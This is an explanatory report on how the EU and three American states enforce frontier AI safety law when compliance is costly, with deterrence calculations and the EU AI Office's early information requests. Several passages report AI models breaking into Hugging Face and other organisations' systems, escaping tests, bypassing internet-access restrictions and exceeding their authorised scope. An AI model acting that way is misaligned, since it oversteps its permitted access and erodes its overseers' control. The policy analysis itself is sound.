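# Enforcing AI safety law when compliance is expensive for developers

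## What enforcing AI safety law involves and who does it

Public authorities enforce AI safety law by making the developers of the most capable AI models obey binding safety rules. They ask for documents, test models, order changes, fine or sue, and in extreme cases take a model off the market. The European Union and the American states of California, New York and Illinois now have such rules. A developer's compliance cost is what it spends on staff, audits and tests, plus any revenue it loses by delaying a model or withholding a feature. Anyone judging one of these laws therefore has to ask whether the regulator still applies a safety rule when it costs a developer money, and why.

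Enforcing a law is separate from passing or amending it. Passing a law creates a duty, which may not apply until later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed the state's act in July 2026, but developers don't have to do anything under it before January 2027. Amending a law changes the duty or the penalty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut the maximum penalties in its law by 90% before the law took effect. A developer's first violation can now cost it at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

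Enforcing a rule means applying its current text, and enforcement can increase even while amendments loosen the rules. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems (those used in hiring or credit scoring, for example) to December 2027 and August 2028. But the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on schedule, six days after the Omnibus came into force (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

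Companies can also comply voluntarily, without pressure from officials. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to meeting the legal duties, while Meta did not, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is not backed by any law. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit (2026) reported in *'Robust Internal Control'*.

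The American state laws penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework, so the state can sue over a promise the company wrote for itself. But the company can also change the framework. New York only requires it to publish the new version, with a justification, within thirty days. A developer can therefore often lawfully drop a commitment it finds too expensive, and the regulator then has no breach to pursue.

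### The laws and their enforcers

The state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The EU AI Act uses a wider category, general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their products. Developers of the most advanced of these models must also deal with "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples.

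The laws differ more in their penalties than in their duties. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, ties the maximum European penalty to a company's size. The American maximums are fixed sums, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* for California, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* for New York, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) for Illinois.

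| Regime | Enforcer | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise training content; for the most advanced models, assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement powers 2 August 2026 |
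| California SB 53 | Attorney General | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services handles filings | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
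| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney General; the state's emergency management agency handles filings | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The European percentage exceeds the fixed €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Ignoring a request for information or access also exposes a company to the full 3%. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for such refusals, but the Act's current text has no such tier. The American sums apply per violation, so the total is hard to calculate. If one defective framework covers four models and stays online for a year, a court would have to decide how many violations that is, because the definitions in the New York and Illinois texts do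 not settle it.

In all three states, only the Attorney General, an elected official, can sue for the main penalties. New York and Illinois also state that their acts give private citizens no right to sue. The New York office that handles filings can itself impose a small penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file a required disclosure statement, or about $365,000 for a whole year.

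### The steps of enforcement

The AI Act sets out the fullest sequence of enforcement steps, starting with informal contact. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, holds "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. Its staff ask how developers assess and reduce risks and push them to do it better. The Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes these talks as the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when they are not enough.

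The next step up is the request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers to which the developer has to reply. *Article 91* obliges the European Commission to state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office sent its first such requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

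The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information already gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside specialists to do the evaluation and ask for access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code.

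American officials have nothing quite like this. The New York and Illinois laws give no agency an express power to test a model, so the state relies mostly on what developers file and what employees or members of the public report. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* fills part of this gap by requiring large developers to hire a private auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the findings. This is closer to an audit of a company's annual accounts than to a government safety inspection. The state receives a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and how much it reveals will depend a good deal on the redactions.

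The next step is a corrective order, which under *Article 93* in the European Commission's edition can require a developer to meet its obligations, or to reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A developer of one of the most advanced models can instead offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

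The European Commission can fine a developer directly if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In the American states, the Attorney General has to bring a civil action and persuade a judge before a developer pays the main penalties.

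Withdrawing a model from the market usually costs a developer more than any other enforcement step. In Europe, Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model without fining the company first. The same article provides for milder corrective orders, and officials can start with a milder or more severe step. The penalty sections of the three state laws provide only for monetary penalties. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the specific penalty for breaking that rule is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

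### Counting enforcement

Staff numbers are the easiest measure of enforcement capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. Politis (2026), in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, gave a total of 71 for that unit and the regulation and compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Budgets show a similar pattern, although New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of supervising them, which should make those budgets less dependent on annual votes in the legislature. All these figures measure capacity, and even a well-staffed office can fail to act.

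Counting requests, evaluations, orders and suits gives a rough measure of what a regulator does, and counting sanctions gives a closer measure of what developers fear. The law's purpose is to change developers' conduct, which is the hardest of the three to measure. If a developer fixes a weak safeguard after a private conversation with the AI Office, the public record may show no action or sanction, just as it would if the developer had responded to customer complaints. Christoph argues that social media platforms took the EU's Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission opened formal proceedings, even though none of the early cases ended in a fine during the first year. That is plausible, but he does not measure how much the platforms changed.

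Enforcement intensity is how much a regulator does relative to the number of firms it supervises and the number of breaches it suspects, so measuring it also takes more than raw counts. Five requests for information would be a lot for an industry of ten companies and almost nothing for one of ten thousand. Few companies train models on this scale, so a single case can change the figure substantially. The number of suspected breaches is also mostly secret. New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their freedom-of-information laws, and outsiders will have only anonymised summaries, due by January 2027 in California, from January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. Until then, they can count regulators' public actions but can't compare them with the number of suspected breaches.

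A count of zero fines is, by itself, little evidence of whether developers are complying with the law. They may all be complying, in which case evaluations and audits should keep finding no breaches, but there must be enough of these checks for that result to be informative. Developers may also be breaking the rules undetected, which is more likely where the regulator has few staff and depends on what companies tell it. The AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models. The number of people using them is one clue to its chances of detecting a breach.

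It may also be too soon for a regulator to have imposed a fine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers of models already on the European market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, and any fine has to wait for preliminary findings and a hearing. A regulator is unwilling to enforce the law only if it knows of a breach, has the people and powers to act, has had time to do so, and still does nothing. Showing unwillingness takes evidence on each of those points, and a binding commitment that settled the case without a fine would be evidence against it.

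### Risk and politics as explanations

Nearly every power described above is discretionary. The Commission may make requests, conduct evaluations and impose fines, and New York's Attorney General may bring a civil action. Once officials decide to punish a violation, the laws require them to fit the penalty to its gravity or severity. There are two broad explanations of how officials decide whether to act.

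Enforcement is risk-driven when its targets, timing and severity follow the expected harm and how much of that harm enforcement can prevent. Risk-driven enforcement can be lenient. For example, a regulator with 36 evaluators might leave a late filing alone so that they can test a dangerous model. Enforcement is politically driven when its targets, timing or severity follow the interests of firms, voters or officials. A government might go easy on a developer because it employs many people or because a rival country is catching up. Politics can also strengthen enforcement, as when a government goes after a developer because the company is unpopular, or because an election is near and the public is frightened.

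Regulatory capture is one way regulation is weakened. The regulated industry, through its own efforts, moves regulation persistently away from the public interest and toward its own. A single lenient decision is not capture, and neither is leniency that voters themselves want because they like a cheap and useful product. Showing capture requires tracing a lasting pattern back to something the industry did, such as lobbying, offering jobs to officials or funding campaigns.

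The two explanations often predict the same event. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The office sent its first formal requests later in August. The timing is equally consistent with a response to new evidence of danger, a response to a politician's demand, or an existing plan to send the requests in the month the office's powers began.

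## How to compare the cost of complying with the expected penalty

A developer that cares only about money will obey a safety rule when breaking it would cost more than obeying it. Before much of an enforcement record exists, an outsider can use this comparison to guess which duties developers will meet unprompted and which ones a regulator will have to work hard to enforce. The guess requires estimates of the compliance cost, the penalty and the probability of getting caught. All three are rough for frontier AI, and counting only the paperwork leaves out most of the compliance cost.

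### What a developer pays to comply

Documents and the staff to write them are the cheapest part of complying. The safety case is a demanding kind of document. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer states an objective (in the paper's example, a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more), argues that the model meets it, attaches test results and sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. An outside party such as an auditor typically reviews the case before the board or a regulator decides. The American state laws require frameworks that cover a whole company, whereas a developer would need a separate safety case for each system.

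Even so, the sums are small for a company of this size. If a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion employs fifty people on compliance at $500,000 each, it spends $25 million a year, or 0.05% of its revenue.

Published estimates do little to help check such guesses. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two figures for the EU AI Act, a cost of up to €400,000 to bring a system into compliance and an overhead of up to 17% on development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study, published three years before the EU adopted the Act and before negotiators added its chapter on general-purpose models. The two figures are far apart for a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier training programme in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, based partly on a consultancy's numbers. If the programme costs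 $500 million, 17% is $85 million, while €400,000 is about 0.1% of the total. Estimates specific to frontier developers are hard to find, so most of what follows relies on the companies' own disclosures, and the companies have an interest in how expensive safety looks.

Outside audits and tests take up engineers' time and add a fee, which the parties rarely publish. If the testers need the finished model before its release, the developer also has to wait for them.

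Security costs more. During the second half of 2026, Anthropic moved its most sensitive training onto isolated computing clusters, fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began replacing outside software with its own, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already shifted dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. A hundred people is about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, which Mowshowitz puts at 5,300 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic was already paying these employees, but it gives up the work they would have done on the next model, and several of them are senior leaders from the teams that build models.

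Withholding a feature or refusing a customer costs revenue. Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Revenue over those months was about $33 billion, so these customers accounted for $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. These are Anthropic's own rules, and some of the violations may have had nothing to do with safety. Anthropic could also have offset part of the loss by selling some of the freed computing power to other customers. Still, the sum is many times the cost of a compliance department, and it depends on how quickly a developer acts on a safeguard it already has.

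### The pauses of 2026

Delays to training and release are the most expensive part of complying. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to accept some delays without a regulator ordering them.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety work fell short. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had also held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a good part of a lead of several months as a result, according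 to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

Tech Trenches is sceptical of the November announcement because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. Anthropic had also already disclosed, in its October prospectus, that it had delayed pretraining a model by more than a month, and the commentary treats the announced delay and the disclosed one as the same. It accepts that there was a delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that Anthropic still released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so customers had new products to buy in the meantime.

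OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September it paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent bypassed restrictions on internet access (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the Wall Street Journal).

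None of these reports gives the cost of a pause, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $344 million a week. It has also promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments of about $270 billion, most of which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. If a tenth of its computing stood idle for six weeks, Anthropic would waste roughly $200 million. The true figure could be much lower, because Anthropic kept smaller research projects going and could use spare chips to serve customers.

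The cost of OpenAI's shelved release is harder to estimate. The company ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The lack of a new flagship model could explain these results, but so could the price cuts OpenAI made in July or the strong model Anthropic released in September. OpenAI also launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October, which may have recovered some of the lost sales.

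These episodes show how much a delay can cost, but they are poor measures of what a law costs. Strictly, the cost of compliance covers only what the developer would not have done without the law. If Anthropic would have waited six weeks anyway, a law requiring a six-week wait costs it nothing extra. Companies also choose when to pause and can stop when the pause becomes too expensive, whereas a regulator might order one just before a major launch, when a delay costs the most.

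### What "cutting into margins" means for a company that loses money

OpenAI had no operating profit for safety rules to cut into in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, which is an adjusted operating margin of −109%. Anthropic was close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion. The two companies calculate revenue differently, so the comparison is loose.

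Investors cover such losses because they expect the company to become far larger. A new compliance department barely changes that expectation, but a delay might, because it postpones revenue and could let a rival take customers permanently. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). One per cent of that valuation is $12.5 billion, more than the company's third-quarter revenue.

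Investors may well not mark a company down for a safety delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced a six-week delay. The rise can't be credited to the delay alone, because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which obliges index funds to buy it, and rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend. But a large fall would have been good evidence that investors saw the delay as expensive, and the shares did not fall.

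How much ground a developer loses to rivals by complying depends on who else has to comply. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a developer that falls two months behind is selling an ageing product. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors "that do not adopt similar constraints". A rule that delays every developer by six weeks leaves their order unchanged. Each still loses some revenue, but much less than if it waited alone, which gives developers one commercial reason to want the same law to bind their competitors. The advantage of a shared delay disappears if the regulator enforces the rule against only one developer, or if a strong rival operates where the rule does not apply.

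### When breaking the rule is cheaper

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*, treated breaking the law as a decision like any other, in which people weigh the gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Applied to a developer, the condition for complying is

p × F + R > C

where p is the probability that the authorities catch and sanction a breach, F is the size of the sanction, R is the reputational loss the developer expects from a breach, and C is the compliance cost. The product p × F is the expected penalty. If a rule costs $10 million to follow and the fine for breaking it is $50 million, a developer with no reputation to lose complies only if it thinks the chance of a fine is above 20%.

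Becker noted that a government can get the same deterrence from rare, heavy punishments as from frequent, light ones, and that the rare ones are cheaper because they need fewer inspectors. Legislatures rule out the cheaper approach when they cap the fine, F. Once F can't rise, the regulator has to raise the probability of punishment, p, which takes staff and access.

The developer also has some control over p, the probability that it is punished. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that decides how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. Its customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. The regulator can punish the vendor only if somebody has produced evidence. Making the system easier to audit raises the vendor's chance of punishment, so the vendor does only the minimum required. Customers who would find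 it expensive to switch have little use for evidence of harm, so they monitor less, which also lowers the vendor's chance of punishment.

In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, harm has a 60% chance of occurring if the vendor does nothing, and the best outcome for society is to eliminate it. When customers are locked in and there are no independent audits, the vendor reduces the chance only to 37%. It falls to 27% if customers can switch easily, and to zero if there are also independent audits. Burnat and Davidson chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the percentages are not forecasts. The mechanism fits the American state laws, which rely on developers' own filings, better than the European law, where the AI Office's powers of access leave the developer less room to influence p.

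Small fines can still work if the regulator chooses its targets well. *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (Harrington, 1988) tries to explain why American firms mostly obeyed pollution rules although regulators seldom inspected them and hardly ever fined them. In its model, the regulator rarely inspects firms with a good record and treats them gently. Any firm it catches breaking the rules goes onto a watch list, with frequent inspections and full fines, and must show that it is complying to get off. A firm on the watch list therefore has a reason to comply beyond avoiding the fine, because complying also earns its way back to lighter treatment.

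An example shows how much the second reason can add. Suppose the regulator inspects trusted firms with a probability of 10% per period and watched firms with a probability of 50%. Only watched firms are fined, the fine is $1 million, and one clean inspection returns a firm to the trusted list. Firms value next period's money at 90% of this period's. A watched firm that violates the rules faces an expected fine of $500,000 per period, but it will comply at a cost of up to about $1.7 million per period, more than three times as much, because complying also gives it a chance to return to the trusted list.

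In the same calculation, a firm facing a cost of, say, $1.5 million still breaks the rule whenever it is on the trusted list, and over the long run it complies only about one-sixth of the time. Targeting is still an improvement, because spreading the same number of inspections evenly would get no compliance from this firm. Compliance one-sixth of the time may be worth having for a pollutant that does its damage gradually, but it is not much protection against a model that could cause a catastrophe the rest of the time. The AI Office could probably use targeting by evaluating the later models of a developer it has caught once. New York and Illinois have no express power to test models, so their threat to a developer would be weaker.

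A further problem with catastrophes, analysed by Steven Shavell (1986) in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, is that a company can't pay out more than it owns. If it could cause harm larger than its assets, the threat of having to compensate the victims is too weak, because the company's loss stops at bankruptcy. Buhl and colleagues count hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as one form of catastrophic risk. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, enough to cover about a quarter of $500 billion in damage. Its owners would also stand to lose the business itself, which investors valued far above its cash, but the business would probably not be worth much after such a disaster.

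Shavell's argument is about compensation after harm. It supports safety rules that apply before any harm occurs, because a developer can easily afford a fine for a missing safeguard. Whether the fine is large enough to change the developer's behavior is a separate question.

Becker's condition also assumes that the firm is out for profit, and developers dispute that this describes them fully. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects (*Anthropic's Form S-1 Registration Statement (2026)*). Its founders will keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders can't easily force them to put profit first. The company could therefore comply even when breaking the law would be more profitable. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thought it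 played down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. The condition is best used to test whether the law would make a developer comply if it had no other reason to.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer the size of OpenAI has finished a new model. A safety rule requires tests that would delay the release by four weeks, and the developer is considering releasing the model without them.

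The example assumes annual revenue of $50 billion, 5% of which the developer would earn only with the new model. It also assumes that the developer never recovers revenue missed during the delay and saves no costs by waiting. Four weeks of delay then cost $50 billion × 4/52 × 5%, or about $192 million. An unconfirmed press report in September put OpenAI's annual revenue rate near $70 billion, which would raise the cost to $269 million. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that the company has since revised the figure to $50 billion, partly because of a different accounting treatment.

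Even if the developer were certain to get caught, California would have to prove 193 separate violations at its $1 million maximum to make the breach unprofitable. New York would have to prove 65, because its fines are higher for repeated violations. Neither number is plausible for one skipped round of tests, so on these assumptions the fines alone give the developer almost no reason to wait.

Penalties may be large enough to enforce cheaper duties. If reporting an incident took $20,000 of staff time, anything more than a 2% chance of a $1 million fine would make reporting worthwhile. But an incident report can also prompt a lawsuit or scare off customers, and a developer that expects either will count it as part of the cost of reporting.

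In Europe, 3% of an assumed $20 billion turnover in the preceding financial year gives a fine of up to $600 million. Ignoring reputation, the developer complies if it puts the chance of that fine above 192/600, or 32%. The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Cost of delay | Fine | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $192 million | $600 million | 32% |
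| Annual revenue of $70 billion | $269 million | $600 million | 45% |
| Previous year's turnover of $30 billion | $192 million | $900 million | 21% |
| Developer saves half the missed revenue in costs | $96 million | $600 million | 16% |
| Delay of twelve weeks | $577 million | $600 million | 96% |
| New model brings in 20% of revenue | $769 million | $600 million | No probability is enough |
| Fine is a quarter of the maximum | $192 million | $150 million | No probability is enough |
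| Developer pays after three years, discounted at 10% a year | $192 million | $451 million in today's money | 43% |

The model's share of revenue is the least certain input. Anthropic's dependence on models less than six months old suggests that 5% could be far too low for a flagship. But most customers keep paying for the old model while they wait, so only the extra revenue the new one would have brought in counts as a loss. Some of that revenue may only be delayed, unless a competitor's next release shortens the model's commercial life.

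The size of the fine is just as uncertain. Skipping one round of tests may not be serious enough for the maximum fine. The fine is also a weaker deterrent for a fast-growing developer, because it is a percentage of last year's turnover, while the revenue at stake is this year's.

Reputation could outweigh everything in the table. If a breach were expected to take just 0.1% off a valuation of $1.25 trillion, R would be $1.25 billion and the developer would comply without any fine. But there is little evidence that customers and investors punish safety failures this way. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI's revenue still grew by nearly 50% in the July to September quarter. Growth might have been faster without the attack, so this doesn't show that R was zero, but it does suggest that a legislature would be taking a risk by relying on reputation to make up for a small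 fine.

### Orders, disgorgement and withdrawal

Fines are only part of F. Courts can also issue injunctions, which order a company to do something or stop doing it, and can require disgorgement, which makes a company give up the profits of unlawful conduct. California seeks both in its suit against OpenAI, as reported in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

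Disgorgement is a weak deterrent when the fine that comes with it is small. In the example, a developer that skips the tests gains $192 million. If it gets caught and has to hand over that gain plus a $1 million fine, it ends up $1 million worse off than if it had complied, and if it doesn't get caught, it keeps the $192 million. Breaking the rule therefore pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 99%. Disgorgement is much more useful on top of a large fine. Added to the $600 million European maximum, it would lower the chance of getting caught needed to deter the developer from 32% to 24%. A court would also have to decide how much profit came from the breach, which is hard when the company as a whole is losing billions.

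An injunction that only makes a developer do what the law already required lets it keep whatever it gained before the order. The injunction becomes a penalty when it requires more than that, such as having an outside monitor approve each new model. If approval added four weeks to each of three releases a year, beyond what the law asks of everyone, the cost in the example would be $577 million a year. Because the order would bind only one company, its rivals could also use the time to catch up.

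Forced withdrawal from the market is an even larger penalty. If the developer earns 20% of its revenue in the European Union and the Commission takes all its models off the market there, each week would cost it $192 million, as much as the whole four-week delay it was trying to avoid. Six months would cost $5 billion, and a 4% chance of that would make compliance cheaper.

It is hard to get developers to believe there is even a 4% chance of withdrawal. Withdrawal also takes the product away from European firms that have built on it, and they will object. Other governments may retaliate. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. So the probability of a penalty (p) tends to fall as its size (F) rises, and a developer's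 lawyers will put a lower probability on a six-month withdrawal than on a fine.

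## What European regulators have done so far

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the European Commission had not announced a fine, a corrective order or formal proceedings against any developer of a general-purpose model. It was known to have sent two rounds of requests for information. More than 30 companies received the first round in August, and OpenAI and Anthropic received further questions in November.

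### A year of duties without penalties

Developers of new general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including the summary of training content that the Act requires. The official said some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

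The Commission also depended on developers' goodwill to examine their models. OpenAI offered it access to a new model, and EU institutions pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos. According to the privacy association IAPP, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesman, said the AI Office would ensure it got access "if needed" once its powers began.

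According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the EU took months to test Mythos following US export control orders, and an EU official conceded that the same problem could arise again. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses access, but a fine can't do much if US law forbids the developer from granting access.

### The August requests

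The Commission almost certainly first used its powers on 24 August, the date given by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models. On Wednesday 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had used them for the first time that week. A legal briefing on Mondaq instead gives 29 August, which fell on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn. The date 1 September also appears in news coverage. Regnier gave the press details that day, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

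In one set of questions, about safety and security, the Commission asked how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. It asked developers of the most advanced models additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include testing for systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

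The other set, about copyright, went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered the Commission's informal questions. Euractiv and the Mondaq briefing count more than 30 companies in this group alone, but according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, Regnier used the same figure for both subjects together. If Euractiv is right, the number of companies that had to answer questions about safety is unknown and could be quite small. The headline figure is therefore a poor measure of how intensively the AI Office enforces the safety rules.

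The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission at first refused to name them. Virkkunen confirmed only that they included some developers of the most advanced models, and said the office had left out some others because it was already in close dialogue with them. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had signed the Code of Practice, so signing does not exempt a developer from formal questions. Christoph points out, however, that under the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the code can expect more such questions.

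The documents' title, "Simple request for information", has caused confusion about whether a developer may ignore them. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The Mondaq briefing describes the same arrangement for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. But requests about general-purpose models come under Article 91, which always requires the developer to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request to a company that doesn't respond and fine it if it ignores that one too. Article 91 does not require a second request, so this is probably how the Commission plans to proceed, not a right that developers have.

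### The November questions

All the companies had replied by 9 November, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. On 6 November, the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

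Virkkunen said the two companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but that officials still lacked an overall picture. She said this was partly because companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This seriously limits an office that relies on developers' reports to detect breaches, because developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

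The Commission read about some incidents in the news, but its officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of the two best-known ones before going public, according to a report on Euronext. That contradicts Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a blog post. The officials were in a better position to know than Benifei, but they also had a reason to appear well informed.

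In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) went further than the Commission had by describing the EU as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. A month later in Lisbon, Virkkunen still spoke of an investigation as a possible next step. The October reports may not concern a new round of requests, since Virkkunen had told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as the August questions. On the other hand, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, tied the requests to the summer's incidents and reported that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

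### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

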